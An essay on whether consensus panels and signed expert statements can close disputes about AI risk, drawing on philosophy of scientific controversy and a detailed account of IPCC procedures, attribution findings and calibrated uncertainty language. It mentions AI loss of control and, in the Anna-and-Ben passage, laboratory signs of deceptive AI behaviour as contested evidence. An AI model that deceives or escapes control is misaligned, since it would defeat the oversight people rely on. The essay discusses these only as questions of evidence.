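# Consensus Assessments and Expert Statements on AI Risk: Can They Settle the Dispute?

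## What it means to close a dispute, and what people dispute about AI risk

Specialists use consensus assessments and expert statements to tell governments and the public where their field stands. An assessment body is a group that reviews existing research on a question and reports the state of that research to decision-makers. A signed statement is a short fixed text that people endorse by adding their names. The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 and whose reports governments accept. Its closest counterpart for AI is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) (the Report), a review of research on advanced AI and its risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and appointed its 40 experts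 in February 2026. The most famous signed statement, from May 2023, is a single sentence in which researchers and company heads put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Whether a panel or a signed statement can end a dispute about events that have not happened depends a good deal on what one means by ending it and on which dispute one has in mind. Climate scientists also argue about the future, but they start from a long record of measured temperatures. People who argue about AI have no record of the event that worries some of them most, which is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Some researchers treat this as a serious prospect, and others consider it barely worth discussing.

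### How disputes end

Between 1978 and 1982, more than thirty scholars in the United States studied how scientific controversies end. Their work led to *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), a volume of essays on four cases: the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. Ethical, economic and political interests shaped each dispute, along with empirical facts.

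Closure, the book's central term, is the point at which a dispute stops being live among the experts concerned, for whatever reason. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp pointed out in his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), that the ordinary word blurs something important, since a controversy can terminate without anyone having reached the truth. He distinguished five types:

- Sound argument closes a dispute when one position is correct and its opponents have no rational ground left.
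- Consensus closes it when the experts settle on a position and the opposition withers, whether or not their reasons were good.
- Procedure closes it when a court, a regulator or a vote puts a formal end to the arguing.
- Natural death comes when people lose interest.
- Negotiation closes it when the parties arrange a compromise that all of them can live with, even if none thinks it ideal.

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science who wrote another chapter, distinguished three ways a controversy can end. As Vallverdú (2005) summarises him in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, a controversy reaches *resolution* when evidence and reasoning end it, *closure* when something else does, such as a new law, and *abandonment* when the participants drop it. McMullin's "closure" is thus narrower than the usual sense of the word. Most of Beauchamp's types fit easily into this scheme. Sound argument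 is resolution, procedure and negotiation are closure in McMullin's sense, and natural death is abandonment. Consensus is harder to classify because it may rest on evidence or on something else, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

Stomach ulcers are a case in which a dispute was closed, in the wide sense, and the experts were wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival bacterial theory, accepted physiology made the stomach seem too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had good reason to prefer a chronic illness to one that a single course of antibiotics would cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself to make his colleagues reconsider. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work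 on the bacteria.

Closure does not require unanimity. McMullin held that a scientific controversy exists only while substantial parts of the community see merit on both sides, and a few holdouts are not a substantial part. The philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of the handful of scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. He also points out that if 100 people each have a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all 100 believe it is under 1%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Anyone who demands complete agreement will therefore hardly ever find a consensus, even where nearly everyone is convinced.

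A dispute can also close for one group and stay open for another. Vallverdú separates researchers, official evaluators, politicians and civil society, and argues that when all four take part, no single closure ends the dispute for everyone. AI risk is a dispute of this kind. A panel might settle a point among researchers while legislators remain divided, or governments might agree on a rule that researchers still argue about.

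### Three senses of "experts agree"

Most simply, people agree when they believe the same thing. They can also accept a text for joint use, which requires less agreement. A writer can report that other people agree without agreeing with them.

The difference between belief and acceptance is central to Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). Miller adopts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that a group holds a view when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's position. They endorse it in the group's work and defend it when they speak for the group, though each may privately doubt it. Gilbert argues that counting the members who hold a view is not enough, because two committees could have the same members, and one could adopt a view after discussion without the other adopting it. Acceptance is also voluntary in a way that belief is not, and people may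 accept a claim because it serves a purpose. In the eighteenth century, the scientists who explained heat by a fluid called caloric all reasoned with it, though some thought the fluid was real and others thought it was a useful device.

So when governments accept an IPCC report, one can infer that they will not contest the text in their dealings with one another, but not that their delegates believe it.

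Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates evidence synthesis, which means collecting and weighing what researchers have found, from consensus formation, which is meant to bring experts who differ to a shared position. He considers the Report the best synthesis available for AI policy and thinks it should remain a synthesis. He thinks nobody was working on forming a consensus (he wrote before the UN Panel existed), and he wants NeurIPS, the large AI research conference, to do it. The opening pages of the 2025 edition support his classification of the Report. The 96 contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions", including major ones, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. A synthesis can record existing agreement, but it can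 also be a good synthesis of a field that has none, so it is a mistake to cite the Report as proof that 96 experts share a belief.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Agreement in any of these senses can be worthless as evidence. Miller asks when an outsider who cannot check a claim independently may infer that it is true because experts agree on it. He answers that the inference is good when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, which requires ruling out other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch. They may share a bias or face misleading evidence, as the ulcer researchers did. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the claim's truth, such as keeping up a united front. Miller proposes three conditions that together make these rival explanations unlikely.

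Social calibration requires that the parties mean the same thing by their terms and share basic assumptions, including standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the document produced by the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one account he cites, delegates could act as if they agreed because nobody had defined "reproductive rights" or "women's empowerment". The condition still allows some disagreement. Physicists differ over what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics and accept what follows from it. Miller counts this as enough, provided the consensus is limited to what the mathematics covers.

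Apparent consilience requires that varied lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, with no contrary findings ignored or suppressed. For example, a pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is probably in the sample. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because there is no neutral method for weighing different kinds of evidence. Reasonable people can start from different prior probabilities, and so can disagree about whether a body of evidence is consilient.

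Social diversity requires that the people who agree differ in the ways that might matter. Suppose several types of study all found passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies had paid for every study. The agreement would be suspect even though the evidence looked varied.

All three conditions come in degrees, and meeting them makes knowledge likely without guaranteeing it. The last, diversity, is the most contested. Miller's later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, sets out the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's reply that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain how people interpret the evidence. That may be right for a field with settled methods, but AI research has fewer of them. It is also exposed to a commercial interest roughly like the tobacco industry's. Bommasani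 grants that NeurIPS depends extensively on industry funding, though he believes that conflict-of-interest rules can contain the problem. Miller's diversity condition therefore looks hard to do without in AI.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher whom Miller discusses, is more sceptical of consensus. She thinks it is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, including success in prediction, and she expects that to be rare. No AI system has yet escaped control in the full sense, so no theory of how that happens can have predicted a case of it. On her view, researchers *ought* therefore to be spread over several theories.

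### Four disputes in one

"AI risk" covers very different kinds of questions, and a short note by Bengio moves quickly from one kind to the next. He added it in January 2025, after the Report had been written, to discuss o3, an OpenAI model that later systems have long since overtaken. He began with test scores. The model had done far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning, including one that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. These scores are *present measurements*. People can dispute them, for instance by asking whether a test measures what its name suggests, but they can also run the test again.

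Bengio then wrote that the results were evidence that progress may stay fast or even accelerate. This is *extrapolation from measurements*, and it assumes that the trend will hold. The scores can't show that it will, but the assumption will be tested fairly soon.

He added that the results bore on several risks, including loss of control. This part of the note involves *claims about systems not yet built*: what goals they might have, whether people could detect and correct those goals, and whether safeguards that work on weak systems would work on strong ones. Scores on a reasoning test are evidence about these questions only when combined with a theory of how capability and danger are connected, and much of the disagreement is about that theory.

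How to respond to AI risk is a question of *values*, and the Report recommends no specific policies. Two people could agree that a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to build it, because one is thinking of the diseases it might cure and the other of the fact that extinction can't be undone. More data would not resolve their disagreement. Engelhardt remarked that people usually expect facts and rigorous reasoning to settle scientific controversies and negotiation to settle political ones, with ethical controversies somewhere in between. If he is right, procedure or negotiation is the reasonable hope for settling disputes over values.

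McMullin divided controversies into those of fact, those of theory, those of principle, and mixed ones. Disputes of fact become rarer as experiments become more precise. Disputes of principle, in which the parties differ over method and over what exists, are the hardest to resolve. Much of the argument about unbuilt AI systems is a dispute of principle, since one side accepts a chain of reasoning as evidence and the other wants to see an example. Vallverdú objects that the types seldom occur separately. This is a good objection in the case of AI, because people who differ about future systems often also interpret today's test results differently.

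### Two people and the same evidence

Suppose Anna gives a hypothesis about AI a 1% probability and Ben gives it 50%. Evidence arrives one observation at a time, and both consider each observation ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, regardless of earlier observations. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each observation multiplies their odds by ten. Anna starts at odds of 1 to 99 and Ben at 1 to 1. After two observations, Anna's odds are 100 to 99 and Ben's are 100 to 1.

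| Observations | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.99% |

By the fourth observation they agree for all practical purposes, and neither had to give up their starting point. But the first observation widens the gap between them from 49 percentage points to 82, and after the second it is still about 49. Someone who checked then would conclude that the evidence wasn't bringing them closer to agreement.

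If Anna thinks the observations carry no information, she stays at 1% while Ben climbs towards certainty, and their estimates never meet. She could have a reason for this. If the observations are signs of deceptive behaviour in laboratory tests, Ben may take them as a sample of what more capable systems will do, while Anna takes them as products of the way the tests were set up. If Ben is the one who sees no information in the observations, he stays at 50%, Anna passes him after two observations, and for a moment they give the same number. A survey taken at that moment would show agreement, but one more observation would end it. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science whom Miller discusses, calls this an accidental consensus, in which people arrive at the same view for different reasons.

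Anna and Ben could also converge by deferring to each other. If each gave the other's opinion the same weight as their own, both would move to 25.5%. They would then agree without having learned anything about AI, and a third person would have little reason to find their agreement persuasive.

Anna and Ben converge in the first case because they share the factor of ten. Measured data tend to supply a shared factor like this. People have tested thermometers against known temperatures and know how often they mislead, so two scientists who expect different things of the climate can still agree on how much weight to give a reading. Measurement does not guarantee such agreement. Miller cites American and Italian physicists who interpreted the same kind of gravitational-wave data by different standards. Still, physicists can build a better detector and look again. For a system that nobody has built,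 there is no record of how often a given warning sign was followed by the danger it warned of and how often by nothing, so Anna and Ben have to argue about the factor itself.

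## How the IPCC produces an agreed account of climate science

The IPCC's job is to produce a text about the climate that 195 governments will accept, which takes much more than scientists agreeing on the measurements. Its authors review the research without pay. Governments decide what the reports cover, comment on drafts and approve the short summary, which is the only part most people read.

### From outline to accepted report

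An assessment cycle lasts five to seven years and opens with scoping. The Bureau, which governments elect to oversee the work, picks experts from a list of nominees to draft an outline of chapter titles and bullet points. Governments then review the outline in plenary and can change its wording. Because the plenary works by consensus, a few governments can delay its approval. De Pryck, who observed plenaries between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. According to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), IPCC vice-chair Diána Ürge-Vorsatz complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or struck out "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the outlines for the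 current, seventh cycle. The outline still leaves authors a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the Bureau of each working group selects them, and it may also choose people whom nobody nominated. A government therefore can't put its own candidate on a chapter or keep someone else's off. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the Bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and normally at least two authors from developing countries. For the physical science report of the sixth cycle, the IPCC called for nominations in September 2017, and the following January the Bureaus chose 198 authors and 36 review editors from 64 countries, by the IPCC's count. Of these 234 people, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition.

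The IPCC divides its authors into three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and ways to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to reduce emissions. A Synthesis Report later combines their findings.

Each group writes a first draft for expert reviewers and a second for experts and governments. At this stage the authors control the text. They may reject any comment, including a government's, but they must answer every one in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have taken the comments seriously. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, the editors must also ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies. De Pryck writes that authors sometimes censor themselves at this point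 because they can guess which sentences a government will refuse.

The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* (2023) reports over 300,000 review comments. Working Group I alone received 78,007, or nearly 400 for each of its 198 authors.

Governments gain real power over the text when they meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers. The session usually takes a week, or two if held online. Delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors judge whether each proposed change still fits the underlying chapters. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, the chair sends them to an informal huddle. If many do, they go to a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The plenary, which treats silence as consent, may then agree on the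 sentence, delete it, or keep it and note the disagreement. Governments usually prefer to have their reservations recorded in the minutes because they do not like being named in the summary.

De Pryck says that the plenary generally cannot accept a change without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it did. This lets the authors keep false sentences out, but it doesn't stop governments from blocking true ones. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that, during the approval of the latest Synthesis Report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the sentence was left out. Authors have some leverage against deletions, though. The philosopher John Broome, an author in the fifth cycle, recalls that governments nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice. The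 authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text by the next day.

Governments review the full chapters less closely than the summary. They *accept* the chapters, which means that they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line. The cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail", and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. Apart from minor edits, the authors may make only those changes after acceptance that bring the chapters into line with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. One would expect the summary to follow the chapters instead, and the procedures do also require it to be consistent with them. But a government that wins a change of wording in the summary can, in principle, cause a change in the chapters as well. In 1995 this possibility led to the bitterest dispute in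 the IPCC's early history.

### One finding through six reports

The IPCC has assessed the human contribution to global warming six times and has stated its main finding with more confidence in each successive report.

| Report | Finding | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could be natural | Unequivocal detection unlikely "for a decade or more" |
| 1995 | Humans influence the global climate | "Discernible", on the balance of evidence |
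| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely (over 66%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of that warming | Extremely likely (over 95%) |
| 2021 | Humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal |

The finding in the middle column changes between reports, so the right-hand column does not show one rising probability. The 1995 finding was that a human influence existed. The 2001 finding was much stronger, that greenhouse gases had caused *most* of the recent warming. "Unequivocal" in 2021 belongs to a weaker claim than "extremely likely" in 2013, because it does not specify how much of the warming humans caused. The 2021 report gave that amount separately, with a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming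 since the late nineteenth century, almost exactly the warming observed.

By 1990 the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, but natural variation could have caused a change of that size. A longer record would make the cause easier to identify, but researchers also found a way to learn more from the existing record, called a fingerprint study. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Researchers therefore ran climate models with different causes included and compared the resulting patterns with the measured one. They also ran the models for simulated centuries with no outside cause, to see how large a pattern chance could produce. By 1995 they had added the cooling effect of sulphate pollution to the models, and the results matched the measurements better.

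By 2001 the temperature record included the very warm late 1990s, and models driven only by the sun and volcanoes could not reproduce the warming since 1950. For the 2007 report, more than a dozen modelling groups supplied simulations, and researchers could detect human influence on every continent except Antarctica. They had also largely resolved why satellites had seemed to show less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface. Much of the difference came from errors in the satellite and balloon data.

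Surface warming had slowed for about fifteen years before the 2013 report, and sceptics emphasised this. The authors nevertheless raised their confidence, because the oceans had kept absorbing heat and human influence could now be seen in the water cycle and in shrinking snow and ice. By 2021 surface temperatures had risen sharply again. For each report the authors had several more years of measurements, some of which could have contradicted their earlier conclusions.

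### Madrid and its aftermath

The evidence was weakest relative to the claim in 1995. Governments met in Madrid that November to approve the Working Group I summary, and they argued mainly about chapter 8, which covered detecting climate change and identifying its causes. Its lead author was the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. After a long argument over one adjective, the plenary settled on a "discernible" human influence in place of the earlier "appreciable".

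Santer then revised chapter 8 to take account of the Madrid discussion and late review comments. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked the revision in the *Wall Street Journal*. He claimed that someone had changed or deleted more than fifteen sections after the contributing scientists had accepted the text. One of the deleted passages had said that no study cited so far showed clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes. Seitz called the revision a corruption of peer review. Santer and some forty colleagues replied that they had followed the IPCC's procedures and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

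Paul Edwards, a historian of science, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, examined the episode in a 2001 paper and concluded that Santer had done nothing improper. Schneider had been in Madrid and was not a neutral judge. He and Edwards also found that the procedures of the time did not deal clearly with changes made between acceptance and printing. As far as anyone has shown, Seitz was wrong about the motive, but he had found a real gap in the procedures. The IPCC now requires such changes to be listed in writing, which leaves much less room for similar charges.

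In 2010 the IPCC had a worse problem, this time over a real error. Working Group II had reported in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific basis, and it stayed in the report although reviewers had questioned it. A few months before the error became widely known, someone had also hacked and published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

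The InterAcademy Council's committee reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall but found that the IPCC's management had not kept pace with the size of the task. It recommended an executive committee, a policy on conflicts of interest, stronger review editors, and clearer handling of sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also found that Working Group II had attached high confidence to statements with little evidence behind them. The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations within two months and had changed its procedures by the end of 2011. Governments now send written comments on the final draft of the summary before they meet, and the IPCC has a protocol for correcting errors. The committee left line-by-line approval in place. It reviewed the IPCC's procedures and did not try to judge whether its account of the climate was right.

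### Counting the papers

Counting papers is one way to check that account without relying on the IPCC. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and found 11,944. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, read the abstracts and rated each paper's position on whether humans were causing the warming. Two thirds of the abstracts took no position. Of the 4,014 that did, 97.1% endorsed human causation. The researchers also asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate them, and the 1,200 who replied gave ratings that produced nearly the same figure, 97.2%.

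Critics objected that the raters already had a view. The economist Richard Tol argued that the ratings were inconsistent, though he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly attributed climate change to humans.

Only 64 abstracts stated outright that humans had caused most of the warming. Most endorsements were implicit, as when a paper on cutting emissions assumes that emissions cause warming. Implicit endorsements are good evidence that researchers accept this claim, but weaker evidence that they have tested it.

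Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with papers published since 2012. In a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 papers, they found four that were sceptical of human causation, and they put the agreement above 99%. This figure generously counts papers that take no position as part of the consensus, but the share stays above 99% without them. Neither study measured agreement on how severe the warming will be or what to do about it.

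The IPCC's authors can no longer read all the published research on climate change. In *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments*, Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues (2025) compared the papers the IPCC cited with all those in the Web of Science database that mentioned climate change. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, puts the share cited at 60% for the first assessment and around 15% for the sixth. The literature has been doubling every 5.1 years. Al Khourdajie allows that some of the fall may be due to authors choosing better papers.

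A random 15% would be more than enough for a finding as well supported as human causation, but the IPCC's authors don't choose papers at random. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that 99.95% of the works cited in the 2021 physical science report were in English, and that three quarters had an author based in the United States or Britain. This imbalance matters less for global temperature than for, say, the effects of drought on farming in a region where few researchers publish in English. Ford and colleagues want assessment authors to rely more on systematic reviews of the primary research, which would give them less to read but make the assessments depend on the quality of those reviews.

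### Did the IPCC form the consensus or record it?

Bommasani treats the IPCC as a model of consensus formation, in which working groups reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. Al Khourdajie describes scientific assessments more modestly, as identifying and communicating areas of consensus. The history of the attribution finding mostly supports the modest description, at least for researchers. In 1990 the IPCC had strong institutional reasons to announce a firm result, but it wrote that one was probably a decade or more away. It strengthened the wording as studies came in. The 1995 report is the hardest case for this view, because one of the main fingerprint studies behind it was not published in a journal until July 1996.

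The paper counts can't settle the matter, because every paper in both studies appeared after the IPCC's first report. Researchers may have agreed partly because the IPCC had already told them what the field thought.

The IPCC did contribute things that the evidence alone would not have supplied. It asked researchers the same question every few years, so anyone could compare the answers. Modelling groups around the world began timing their joint experiments to its reports. The World Climate Research Programme organises these experiments, in which each group runs its own model with the same inputs. Differences in the results therefore come from the models rather than from their builders' assumptions about emissions. This is close to what Miller means by social calibration.

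The IPCC also made specialists talk to one another. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) attended twelve author meetings in the sixth assessment cycle and conducted over 200 interviews. They describe how authors from Working Groups I and II had to build trust and a common vocabulary before they could write about risk together. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that much of an assessment's value lies in such discussions. The discussions form a kind of consensus, though more about how to describe the evidence than about what the evidence is.

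The case that the IPCC helped form agreement is much stronger for governments. Few of them could have checked the fingerprint studies, and once they have approved a wording, they do not usually reopen it in the UN climate negotiations. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming shows the limits of this commitment. It led researchers to study a lower limit than the 2°C they had been working with, and governments approved its summary line by line. The United States then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report.

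Governments can hold up an IPCC assessment most easily by not agreeing on its deadline. They have argued since 2024 over whether the seventh assessment should be ready for the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. European countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries want it in time. India, Saudi Arabia and others want some of the reports in 2029, and say that a faster schedule would shut out researchers from poorer countries. In October 2026 a plenary in Addis Ababa ended without a decision, the sixth failure in a row according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The dispute is not about whether humans are warming the planet. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors have since said in an open letter that they will keep working, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite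 deadlock*, but they can't publish an IPCC report until governments agree to accept it.

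## How the IPCC treats futures it cannot measure

Climate scientists cannot measure the sea level in 2100 or how much coal people will burn in the 2070s, but governments ask the IPCC about both. Its answers are climate science's closest equivalent to forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built. The IPCC has assessed the strength of warming, ice sheets and future emissions for long enough that we can judge how it handles such questions. It has substantially narrowed its range only for the strength of warming, and did so in 2021, after new evidence had come in. Otherwise its authors reported their disagreement, put it in a qualification, or left it out of the headline figure.

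### A fixed vocabulary for doubt

The IPCC usually handles such questions with calibrated language, a set of fixed words for degrees of confidence or probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two scales, which the sixth assessment also used.

*Confidence* describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects the ratings to the level, and the level is not a probability. Because the level combines both ratings, a reader who sees "medium confidence" can't tell whether experts disagree about robust evidence or agree about limited evidence. Bommasani credits calibrated terms with letting the IPCC reflect disagreement without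 forcing a consensus. The terms reflect it fully only for readers who look up the chapter, where the authors must explain how they chose the level.

*Likelihood* is a probability put into words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

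The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", because the term is reserved for probabilities between 33% and 66%. They can base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or expert views, but only if they know enough. If they know a great deal, they should publish a full probability distribution. If they know less, they may be able to give only a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of change. Where nobody understands a process well or can measure it, they should give only their ratings of evidence and agreement, with an explanation, and no likelihood or confidence level. Many claims about loss of control of AI would belong in this last group, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds few methods for putting probabilities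 on catastrophic AI scenarios.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to rate the certainty of causes and effects separately. It may be very uncertain whether an ice sheet will collapse but nearly certain what a collapse would do to coastal cities, and a single rating for both would hide that difference.

The guidance warns that people who discuss an estimate tend to converge on it and become too sure of it, and that they tend to stay close to earlier figures. It therefore advises each author to write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. It also encourages authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end, because such outcomes can matter a great deal if they are large or irreversible.

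Government delegates also argue over the IPCC's fixed vocabulary. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, the Saudi delegation repeatedly objected to uncalibrated wording when governments approved the physical science summary in 2021. It opposed "dominant", for instance, because the word is not on the IPCC's scales. Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary's authors had called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. They replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

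### What readers make of the words

Calibrated language works only if readers attach roughly the same numbers to the words as the authors do, and most of them don't. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them altered, and estimate the probability the report's authors had in mind. "Very likely" meant more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers read it as less than 70%.

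One group could consult the IPCC's conversion table whenever they liked, which helped only a little. Printing the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more. It reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, which is still a lot for people who had the range in front of them.

The errors tended towards the middle of the scale. Without printed numbers, the median interpretation of "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, was 33%. The researchers may have caused some of this error by rewriting four sentences to balance the terms, which produced double negatives, such as that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent.

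Budescu and others then ran a larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) told the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample took the terms to be closer to 50% than its authors intended. Most thought "very likely" meant about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting numbers beside the words helped again, and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found the same in a separate experiment with 1,202 participants.

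Budescu also wanted the IPCC to redraw the boundaries between the terms to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues tried this on British and Australian responses, about 40% of readings fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) that the IPCC had not updated its framework a decade after adopting it.

Readers may also take a low probability as a sign that experts disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took both phrases to mean roughly 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, against 22% when the scientist spoke of a small possibility. The participants also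 saw a graph of modelled sea-level rises and picked one that fitted the phrase. For "unlikely", 60% picked a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". So if a panel calls a catastrophe unlikely, and means up to a one-in-three chance, many readers may conclude that the evidence doesn't support it at all.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences group chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, relying mainly on the models of two research teams. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and went back to 1.5°C in 2013.

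After thirty-four years of research, the estimated range for climate sensitivity was the same, but its meaning had changed. The early IPCC reports attached no probability to the range. By 2007 it was a "likely" range, with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes a 1998 analysis by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, which treated climate sensitivity as an unusually stable boundary object, something that different groups can all work with even if they understand it differently. A stable range was convenient for policymakers, who could plan around familiar figures. It also looks rather like the anchoring on earlier figures that the guidance tells authors to avoid.

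In 2013 the IPCC also dropped its best estimate, which had been 3°C in the previous report. It explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree on one. Studies of recent warming had been giving lower values than most climate models. Giving only a range was an honest way to report the disagreement, but a participant in an online discussion hosted by Pearce (2013) pointed out that a bare range does not show whether the values in it are evenly spread or skewed.

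In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues (2020) brought together much of the evidence that finally narrowed the range. They treated the problem as one of energy balance. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A warmer planet loses more heat to space, and the warming stops once this extra loss reaches 4 watts. If each degree of warming adds 1.3 watts to the loss, the planet warms by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1°C. If each degree adds only 0.9 watts, it warms by 4.4°C. Scientists agree fairly well on the 4 watts but disagree about how much more heat the planet loses with each degree, which depends on clouds and other feedbacks.

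Researchers can study the feedbacks directly, for example by observing how clouds respond to warmer seas. They can also look at how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, but air pollution has masked some of that warming, and nobody knows exactly how much, so the temperature record does little to rule out high sensitivities. The last ice age provides better evidence on this, because scientists have estimates of how cold it was and of how greenhouse gases and ice cover differed from today's. If sensitivity were above 4.5°C, the planet should have been colder than it was, and Sherwood and colleagues count this as strong evidence against values that high. None of the three lines of evidence fits easily with a value below 2°C.

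Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that no line of evidence is conclusive by itself, and that individual scientists generally understand only one or a few of them fully. They combined the lines with Bayes' rule, as Anna and Ben did with their observations. For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how probable each line of evidence would be and multiplied the results. Suppose that each of the three lines were three times as probable with a sensitivity of 3°C as with one of 1.5°C. Although none would persuade a sceptic alone, together they would favour 3°C by 27 to 1.

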